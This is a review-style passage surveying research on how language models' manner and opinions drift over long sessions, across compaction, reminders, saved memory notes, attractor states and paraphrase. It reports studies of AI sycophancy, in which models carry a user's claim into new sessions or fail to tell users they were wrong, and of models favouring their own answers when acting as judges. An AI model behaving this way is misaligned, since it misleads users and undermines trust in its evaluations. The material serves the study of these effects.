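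This result is evidence against a general drive for coherence, because such a drive should apply most strongly to contradictions in a model's own identity. Predictive coherence can explain the result more easily, because the system prompt is strong evidence about the character, and a character usually endorses its own description even if the description is muddled. The result counts less against motivated self-consistency as defined here, which concerns a model's past acts. The models had not written these identities, and switching would itself have been inconsistent with the current one. The experiment used only ten runs for each combination, and its results were reported without margins of error.

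Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own identity, but sometimes found reasons to keep that identity anyway. It called the tensions productive, or decided that somebody had inserted the contradictory sentences as a test and that it could ignore them. The experimenter found no example of it making such excuses for an identity it did not have. People defend their own inconsistencies in much the same way, so this fits a simulated motive well. But some of the excuses were correct, because the contradictory sentences were in fact a test.

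## What happens to drift when the context is cleared, summarised or carried into a new session?

A language model computes everything in a conversation from the text it reads, so changing that text is a good way to find out what drift depends on. A change in a model's manner or opinion could persist after a reset, a compaction or a move to a new session in three ways. An operator may have carried over some of the old text. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that conversations don't change, may make the same behaviour likely in every session. Or a developer may have trained a later model on transcripts of earlier conversations.

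### Asking questions of a copied session

The most detailed evidence on long sessions comes from *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 57 real work sessions from 29 donors. In most of them, a model had written software through Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, programs that let a model read files, run commands and edit code for hours. An assistant asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat will often say it has none, but after a long coding session the same model may say it prefers Python because the feedback is instant.

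Asking such a question during a session would add it to the context and might affect everything that followed, so the researchers copied the context at a chosen point, asked the question in the copy and then discarded the copy. Their main measure used five questions about the assistant as a programmer, such as whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3, with 3 for the cautious manner of a typical assistant and 0 for an unhedged personal claim.

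Length alone might also change a model's answers, so the researchers asked the same questions after filler (meaningless text with the same number of characters and the same division into turns as the real session). The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83.

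They gave 23 models from ten organisations the same session of 1,242 user turns and asked all but one of them the questions at 12 points during it. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. Questions with a factual answer, such as 7 times 8, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models that answered them. Models that drifted became more likely to claim tastes and experiences, but their scores on questions such as "Who are you?" barely changed.

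A small gap does not always mean a model is stable. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05 but scored only 0.88 after filler. Ding and colleagues consider the gap an important puzzle. The model already claimed preferences freely, so the session could hardly make it claim more.

The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. Claude Sonnet 5's gap was 0.20 against meaningless filler text and 0.68 against a fresh session with an empty context, which suggests that most of its difference from a fresh session came from having a long context of any kind.

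The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge put Sonnet 5's gap at 0.17, while figures from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed better about which models drift more. Counts of phrases such as "I don't have" and "my favorite", which don't require a judge, also showed the change in the main session. Among the newer models added in September 2026, the main judge put the gap at 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

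### Early drift in somebody else's transcript

Drift appeared early and then stayed roughly level, whereas it should increase throughout a session if it came from a growing number of commitments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step of the main session, and Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.64 after five. Sonnet 4.6's gap rose from 0.04 after five steps to 0.68 after 25. Across all sessions, Sonnet 5's gap was slightly smaller towards the end than at the beginning. Drift would level off like this if it came from the model inferring what sort of character is speaking, because a few turns can be enough to settle that. In the earlier example with two characters, three opinionated lines were nearly enough.

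The exact history hardly mattered either. Shuffling the session, or substituting an unrelated real one, changed Sonnet 5's average score by no more than 0.02 points. If a model were trying to stay consistent with particular things it had said, it should matter what those things were, so this kind of drift is probably not self-consistency in that sense. The model seems instead to take its manner from the kind of conversation it is in. We can't conclude much from this about the kitchen example, where the assistant had given an opinion and later defended it, because a coding session probably contains few earlier remarks about the assistant's tastes, and so it usually had no opinion to defend.

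Most of the 23 models were also reading a session they had not written. It came from Claude Code, so models from other companies may simply have picked up Claude's manner. The result shows that a transcript can change a model's manner even when another model wrote it, but not how far each model would drift in a session of its own, which Ding and colleagues list as untested. They attribute the main session to Sonnet 4.5, and six other models had larger gaps than Sonnet 4.5, so there is no sign that having written the session strengthened the effect. But Sonnet 4.5 scored only 1.47 after filler, so its score could not fall as far as most models' could.

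### Summaries

Coding programs compact the context when it grows too long. Ding and colleagues compared Sonnet 5's drift gap before and after each of the 169 compactions in the 57 sessions. The gap changed by an average of −0.03 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.02), so compaction neither removed the drift nor made it worse.

The summaries did not necessarily carry the drift across. In the main session, the researchers took each "after" copy 100 steps after the compaction, and three of the four Claude models they examined closely had drifted within 25 steps of the session's start. The drift could therefore have disappeared at the summary and come back before anybody measured it. Since an unrelated session shifts a model just as much, the new work after the summary would have been enough to bring the drift back. Someone running a coding assistant still cannot rely on compaction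 to restore its usual manner for long. To find out what a summary carries, researchers would have to ask their questions directly after it and vary how firmly the summary describes the assistant's earlier statements.

### Reminders at different times

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift with a single reminder of about 78 tokens. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and gave an example of answering a request with a one-line command. They compared it with placebos, which had the same four-message shape but concerned something unrelated. These are Sonnet 5's average scores in ten sessions:

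| Text inserted into the session | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, given before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and a half of the reminder's improvement, so any short, orderly exchange seems to bring back some of the model's usual manner. In a separate test with strict output formats, such as a table with fixed columns, the placebo did almost as well as the reminder. Sonnet 5 met the format in 82 percent of cases with no insertion, 90 percent with the reminder and 89 percent with the placebo.

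The rest of the improvement is hard to interpret, because the reminder nearly supplies the answers. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will probably deny having a favourite language, whether or not it had drifted. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler, but the reminder raised its score to 2.77. Since the model wasn't cautious earlier, the reminder must have introduced this caution rather than restored it.

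The reminder's effect on Sonnet 5 lasted for at least 100 further messages. Restating the session's original goal was much less effective, and the effect faded. Both texts stayed in the context, so a reminder's content seems to matter more than its presence.

Leins and colleagues tested the timing of reminders in 1,200 conversations with the simulated student described earlier, whose symptoms faded as the student talked to a friend. Some conversations had reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24. Others had one whenever the symptom ratings moved more than a set amount from their starting level. A two-sentence reminder slowed the decline by 22 to 27 percent, and repeating the whole description of the student slowed it more. Waiting for drift had no overall advantage over the fixed schedule. The ratings passed the limit so often that these conversations typically received four or five reminders instead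 of three.

A more specific instruction worked much better. A second model compared the student's recent behaviour with its starting level, symptom by symptom, and wrote a few sentences about what to change. This slowed the decline by 87 percent but, like the other reminders, did not stop it completely. The average final rating was 18.9, compared with 7.6 without any reminder. However, the second model worked from the same ratings the researchers used to measure success, so the improvement may be partly specific to those ratings.

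The fixed reminders also wore off quickly. Ratings stayed about level over stretches of conversation with a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches without one, though the stretches without one include the steep early decline. The researchers deleted each reminder after one reply but kept the reply. If the model had a strong tendency to stay consistent with its latest words, that in-character reply should have helped keep the next ones in character. It did not help much, although the context also contained many earlier replies that had drifted.

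### Notes in a fresh session

A full reset removes any drift that depended on the old conversation, but many products then put some text back. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes personal-assistant software that inserts two files each time it calls the model. One describes the assistant's role and style, and the other lists what it has learned in earlier sessions. In products like this, a persona persists because the developers have the model read about it every time. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) gives consistency as a reason for storing such information, since an assistant with a record of its own commitments can avoid arbitrary changes of stance.

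Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested what happens when an assistant writes the notes itself. In one task, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends cataloguing and keeping everything, which the user calls Sentimental Archiving. The researchers then cleared the conversation and started a new session in which the assistant could read only its own notes. When someone asked for a guide to clearing a cluttered room, without mentioning the method, the assistant recommended Sentimental Archiving.

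Across 16 models and two assistant programs, answers in the new session relied on the user's claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the assistant had saved it, against a baseline of 35.6 percent where it had not. The assistants chose what to save, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways, but the difference was still 28 percentage points between runs of the same task.

An experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, gives better evidence that the notes are a cause of answers that rely on the claim. In one of the programs, a strong instruction against saving the claim reduced saved claims from 22.8 to 14.2 percent of runs, and answers relying on the claim fell from 35.3 to 29.3 percent. The rate of such answers differed by 32.5 percentage points between the two groups above. If saving the claim caused that whole difference, the fall of 8.6 points in saved claims should have reduced these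 answers by about 3 points, but they fell by 6. The instruction probably also changed how the assistant wrote the notes it did save, since fewer of them presented the claim as an established fact or preference.

In 38.8 percent of runs, the assistant's note gave the claim more authority than the user had, and in 25 percent it left out whose claim it was. A passing opinion could become a description of the user's philosophy. Even when the questions in the new session came from a different field, reliance on the claim rose from 17.8 percent without a note to 43.4 percent with one.

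Retracting the claim in conversation reduced reliance on it less than asking the assistant to edit its notes did. For MiniMax-M3 in the same program, reliance on the claim within the same field fell from 36.3 to 33.6 percent with a retraction and to 30.3 percent with a request to edit the notes. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two rounds of editing, so a claim can apparently lose influence without being removed, perhaps because the note now describes it as doubtful. Predictive coherence would lead us to expect this, since a doubtful note is weaker evidence about how the assistant should answer.

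*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversations that people had held for their own purposes. Thirty-eight students talked to a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online forum posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full history, or with a short profile drawn from that history. The researchers counted how often a model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

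| Model | No context | Change with full history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable after unrelated synthetic conversations, so some of its change had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect on Sonnet 5.

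As expected, the five models in *PersistBench* (2026) were much less likely to agree too readily with users when they could not read stored memories, though they still did so in about 30 percent of cases. The model that judged the answers could see the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted some answers that agreed with them only by chance. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) notes that a stored belief can influence an answer even if the user never repeats it.

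These experiments all concern what a user said or believed, so they show that notes can carry agreement with a user into a new session, but not that an assistant will keep defending its own earlier advice. Researchers could test this by giving one new session a note that the assistant had recommended green, and another a note that a decorator had recommended it. As explained earlier, both explanations predict that the first note would have the stronger effect, so the experiment would measure persistence but not identify its cause.

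### The same ending with nothing remembered

Separate sessions can also end alike when no text passes between them. An attractor state is a condition that conversations tend to reach from many different starting points. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, copies of the same model talked to each other for 30 turns after one of five openings. Each model reached roughly the same kind of ending from all five. One pair ended up repeatedly telling each other that climbing grades are local. However, all five openings invited the models to talk freely, so the starting points barely differed.

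Ko and Geiping used a wider range, with debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each model's final replies into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then divided the distance to the nearest other model's replies by the spread among the model's own. They treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region. But they measure distance as the average squared distance between the two models' replies, which includes the spread of both, so two models with equal spread and completely overlapping final replies would score 2. Their eight models scored between 1.5 and 4.1, four of them below 2, so this measure does not show that every model has its own region. Their repeated debates are better evidence, because they ended in similar places despite different random draws.

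*The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains how a small bias could produce such an ending. A model's tendency to mention consciousness or gratitude may be too slight to notice in one reply, but it compounds when each reply builds on the last. Suppose every turn moves the conversation a tenth of the way from its present subject towards one the model favours. After 30 turns, only 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, of the original difference between two openings remains. Without any bias, conversations that start alike end up in different places, as in the earlier example with two characters. So when many separate sessions converge, the cause is more likely to be in the weights than in anything that came up early in one of them.

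Training can change where conversations end. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the author reports that an OLMo model from an early stage of post-training mostly repeated words, as its base model did, and that later versions ended more coherently. A reader asked whether the endings reveal what models prefer. Another replied that they may only reflect small habits at each step, just as someone can finish a bowl of crisps without enjoying the last few. An ending that every session reaches is no better evidence of a motive for consistency than of a preference, because a model can reach it without any commitment to what it said at the start.

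Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) examined both weights and context in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They gave eight models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, ten times each, with nothing else in the context. Each model's answers varied little between runs, although it had no access to its earlier answers. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive than the base model did, so post-training probably changed this outlook.

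The researchers also had copies of six models talk to each other for 60 messages. Several came to express the mixture of gratitude and spirituality that Anthropic had seen in Claude. Leaving a finished dialogue in the context changed the models' answers to the questionnaires and made their responses to harmful requests safer. So drift does not always make behaviour worse, and a model can show a different outlook with a dialogue in its context than it shows from its weights alone.

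A study of persistence therefore needs to measure how often the model gives the same answer without the earlier conversation. If an assistant recommends green in 60 percent of fresh sessions, it will often repeat its earlier advice even if the earlier session has no effect. Only a higher rate after an earlier recommendation would show that something had carried over. The runs without a saved note in the experiment by Mao and colleagues provide a comparison of this kind.

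### Transcripts that enter later training

Behaviour can also pass from one conversation to another through training, though more slowly. *llms roleplay characters* observes that the first chatbots had no examples of other chatbots to learn from, whereas newer models are trained on plenty of text about how language models behave, and there is some evidence that they act accordingly. If that text includes transcripts of drifting assistants, a later model may learn to predict that an assistant will drift, even in a session with no example of drift.

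Companies can also train a model directly on another model's replies, which is called distillation. Ding and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic of 16 million queries to Claude from suspected distillation campaigns by other developers. Such training could help explain why other companies' models took on Claude's manner so readily, but Ding and colleagues doubt that it explains their results, partly because some of the models they tested, such as Llama 3.3 70B, did not drift.

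Repeated training on model output can strengthen a tendency across generations, much as a conversation can across turns. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), five separate series of models became more alike over ten generations, and a standard measure of the difference between their texts fell from 0.042 to 0.019. All five moved towards more regular word forms and a narrower range of grammatical constructions. The paper interprets this shared endpoint as the model's implicit prior over language.

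That experiment concerned grammar, and none of this work tests whether training on a particular drifted conversation changes a later model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same conversations, one with the drifted replies and one with those replies replaced by replies from fresh sessions. If only the first copy then drifted in new conversations, the drift would have persisted through the weights despite every reset and without any notes, and would look to a user like any other disposition of the model.

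## Does a model's consistency survive paraphrase?

Paraphrase can help show whether an earlier statement affects a model through its words, its meaning or its author. Researchers can reword a question and check whether the model takes the same position, or they can reword the model's earlier statement and check whether it still affects later answers. Many studies reword questions, but very few reword the model's statements.

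### Rewording the question

Suppose the user asks "Should I go with cream, then?" and the assistant recommends green in 60 percent of fresh sessions and 90 percent of sessions where it has already leaned towards green. The earlier remark adds 30 percentage points. If the user instead asks "Is there anything wrong with what my flatmate wants?", the figures might be 45 and 75 percent. The assistant's opinion then depends on the wording, but the remark still adds 30 points. If the second wording gave 60 and 65 percent, the opinion in fresh sessions would be the same for both wordings, but the remark would add only 5 points.

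Explaining drift requires knowing whether a model's earlier remark still affects its answers under paraphrase. Most published studies measure only how stable the answers are under paraphrase in fresh sessions, where there is no earlier remark. Their results are still useful, because a remark's effect is hard to measure when the wording of the question also changes the answer.

Early results conflicted. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) as finding that small changes in phrasing can affect a model's answers more than differences between preferences do. But *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested several models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics and found them relatively consistent across paraphrases. Post-trained models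 were less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others, and 165 people showed the same pattern. Base models were more consistent than post-trained ones, so a stable stance does not depend on assistant training.

More recent models also keep most of their verdicts when a scenario is reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same moral verdict on both versions of at least nine of the ten scenarios tested. Ten pairs are too few to estimate the rate of agreement precisely.

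Overall scores are less stable under paraphrase than individual answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to translate the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, into German and back. Models' answers to the original and reworded statements remained strongly correlated, yet in English the economic scores of four models moved by 0.9 to 2.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The scoring system helps explain this. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it and found that only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on one of these 18 changes the score by 1.11 points on average, so two such switches could produce most of the 2.5-point shift.

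Some of the changes in a model's answers after a paraphrase would occur without any rewording. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the same survey to the same model twice, its answers to a question differed 13 percent of the time on average, compared with 22 percent for two different models. Claude Opus 5's answers differed between runs 5 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's 21 percent. A paraphrase can also change the question by accident. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the incomplete opening of a survey question and wrote five versions that nobody could answer with the original options.

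### A preference for a word

A model can look consistent because it favours a particular answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether using a tool in a given situation would be a wise choice, and then reversed the question with words such as "unwise" or "mistake". Four of the models mostly answered "No" to both versions, which made them appear to oppose using the tool under one wording and favour it under the other. Similarly, an assistant that says "No" twice in a conversation may have no underlying opinion.

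Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this habit in 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. They used a personality questionnaire in which some statements express a trait and others its opposite, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Let F be the average answer to the first kind and R the average answer to the second, on a scale from 1 to 5. Then

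trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3.

Someone who answers 4 and 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. Someone who answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1 towards agreeing.

This kind of bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Even a modest bias would account for a large share of the variation between models if they had similar personalities, and their trait scores did cluster near the midpoint. The ten proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person on two of the five traits, and about twice as much on two others.

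Khan and colleagues note long-established evidence that people's ratings also depend on the design of the rating scale. In their own experiment, they gave 180 opinion questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models, and either reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of people's average answers across countries. The experiment doesn't show that people would have been steadier, because nobody gave them the same altered surveys.

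### Rewording after a conversation

A few experiments come closer to measuring whether a conversation's effect survives rewording. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), models favoured their own group more after more rounds of interaction. In the nine stronger models where this effect was clearest, it persisted under every rewording of the prompt, so it evidently depended on something more general than a particular phrase. However, the history also included what others had done, so the effect may not come from consistency with the model's own choices.

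Deployment context can affect a model's preferences much more than the wording of a question does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences across deployment contexts and across two wordings. Changing the context produced a statistically significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons, and changing the wording did so in 10 percent.

Stable answers across separate conversations also do not reliably predict stable answers within one. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a questionnaire about their symptoms. For five of six models, scores varied between separate conversations by only 2 to 4 percent of their average. But scores rose over nine exchanges about neutral subjects in four of the five models tested.

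A questionnaire can also miss drift. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared the self-ratings of models playing a character with observers' ratings of them. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-ratings for characters with strong traits rose by 0.2 points on average, while the observers' ratings fell by between 2.7 and 4.0 points, depending on the format of the character's description. Paraphrasing the description barely changed the decline. The models kept describing the character the same way after they had stopped behaving like it, so even if a model repeats its opinion under every wording, its behavior may still have drifted.

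### Rewording the earlier statement

In the kitchen conversation, the assistant said it leaned slightly towards green because the cupboards were already pale. A researcher could replace this with "Of the two, the darker shade has a small edge, given how light the units are," which keeps the opinion and its strength but changes most of the words. The researcher could also keep most of the words and reverse the opinion: "I wouldn't lean even slightly towards green just because the cupboards are already pale." In every version, the text stays in the assistant's turn, and the flatmate's preference for cream comes after it.

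Who does the rewording matters because a model may recognise its own style. The table shows how strongly the assistant should defend green in each version, depending on what the model responds to.

| Text in the assistant's turn | Words | Meaning | Its own style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original remark | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly |
| Same opinion, reworded by the same model | Weakly | Strongly | Strongly |
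| Same opinion, reworded by another model | Weakly | Strongly | Weakly |
| Similar words, opposite opinion | Strongly | It should defend cream | No clear prediction |

Few experiments paraphrase a model's output before the model reads it again, and none of those described here makes this full comparison. The closest is *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025). Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons. Each model then judged whether its own answer or another model's was correct. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

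Models acting as judges were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers after another model replaced two words in those answers with synonyms. For instance, Kimi K2 chose the correct answer in 32.2 percent of these cases, up from 28.8 percent, and Mistral Small in 33.5 percent, up from 26.8 percent. The same changes had much less effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers, and human raters saw no difference in quality, so the synonyms had not simply made the answers worse.

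Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judges had become worse at recognising their own work. When asked directly which answer was theirs, the judges did identify it less often, but some models barely changed. Kimi K2's rate fell from 67.0 to 65.9 percent. Mistral Small identified its own answer only 8.3 percent of the time even before the synonyms were substituted, yet its judgements improved more than Kimi K2's. The synonyms may therefore have worked partly by making the text less familiar, without affecting what the judge could report about its author.

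The researchers then had each judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own style. The judges' preference for their own answers grew, which suggests that style was not the only cause. With both answers in a familiar style, the judges apparently chose the one they agreed with. But style could also outweigh agreement. When the researchers swapped the explanations, the three stronger models more often chose the other model's correct option if it came with an explanation they had written themselves.

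These results show that both wording and opinion can influence a model's judgement of its own text. They are weaker evidence about commitment, because the judges read their old answers as candidates in a new task, not as something they had said earlier in the conversation. The self-preference may also be smaller than it looks. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusted such measurements by comparing judges with reference models, the self-preference of Qwen 2.5 32B on mathematics problems fell from 46.6 to 8.3 percent.

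### Meaning, standing and authorship

Other experiments keep the content of an earlier answer and change how the conversation presents it. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, had Qwen3.5-27B answer multiple-choice questions with a few sentences of reasoning. Ni then showed the model the same text, either in its own previous turn or as another participant's solution, followed by advice to choose a different option. In both presentations, a correct worked answer made the model less likely to follow wrong advice. A wrong one reduced how often the model accepted a brief correction from 80 percent to 23 percent.

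Ni used the same words under both labels, so the experiment does not separate wording from meaning, but it does show that an earlier answer can have a strong effect even when it is not the model's own. Gemma's first answers lost their effect when a message credited them to another model, but those answers contained no reasoning.

Whom a position is credited to can affect whether a model keeps it, even when the content is the same. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a position on a moral dilemma that they had not originally preferred, and credited it to the model, the user or another AI system. Models kept the position more often when the message called it their own. The effect came from the word "your", not from the accompanying instruction "Note that". Older models kept a position credited to themselves 31 to 74 percentage points more often than one credited to another AI. The gap was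 5 to 27 points in newer models, with GPT-5.4 at the low end.

How firmly a conversation asserts a claim can also affect whether a model repeats it. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), models that had accepted a false claim repeated it in 70 of 167 cases when the conversation still asserted the claim and included the assistant's false answer, but in only 13 of 167 when the conversation presented the claim as an unverified quotation. Both explanations predict this difference, so a fair paraphrase of the remark about green has to be as firm as the original.

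Paraphrasing the assistant's turn probably doesn't remove every sign that the model wrote it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found an internal pattern that distinguishes a model's own messages from the same text in a user's message. Removing the pattern made models stop claiming their own messages, and adding it made them claim some of the user's. A remark that somebody else reworded would still be in the assistant's turn, so it would probably still produce this pattern, even though its wording would be less predictable to the model. If rewording weakened the remark's effect, the unfamiliar style could be the cause, and the model might still treat the remark as its own.

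### Copying words and copying meaning

Language models have a well-studied mechanism for repeating text. Certain attention heads, the parts of the network that draw on earlier words, find a previous occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever came after it. If the assistant wrote "I'd go with green" once, these heads make "green" more likely the next time it writes "I'd go with". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that other heads copy meanings instead of exact words. When they disabled the word-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

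Armstrong's experiment with inserted answers gives some idea of how much models copy an earlier word. If copying were all they did, an earlier "Yes" would always make another "Yes" more likely. This happened for every pair of questions with Qwen3-0.6B, the second-smallest model, but for only 19 percent of pairs with Llama 3.1 8B and 36 percent with Llama 3.1 70B. It happened for 93 percent of pairs with the base version of Mistral 7B and 48 percent with the post-trained version. Word copying therefore can't explain the effect in most of these models.

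An effect in the other direction isn't always a sign of understanding, though. Some pairs asked whether a group of people is honest and whether it is trustworthy, and a coherent speaker would usually give the same answer to both. The effect may arise partly because a model playing a survey respondent expects a mixture of answers. The internal patterns that the inserted answers produced are better evidence that content matters. The more similar these patterns were for two questions, the more an answer to one tended to shift the other in the same direction, even after Armstrong controlled for similar wording.

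If the assistant defends green after a verbatim copy of its remark but not after a paraphrase, it is probably copying surface patterns. If it defends green just as much after a paraphrase, that rules out only surface copying, the shallowest version of predictive coherence. The assistant could still be copying the remark's meaning, continuing a coherent character or acting on a motive.
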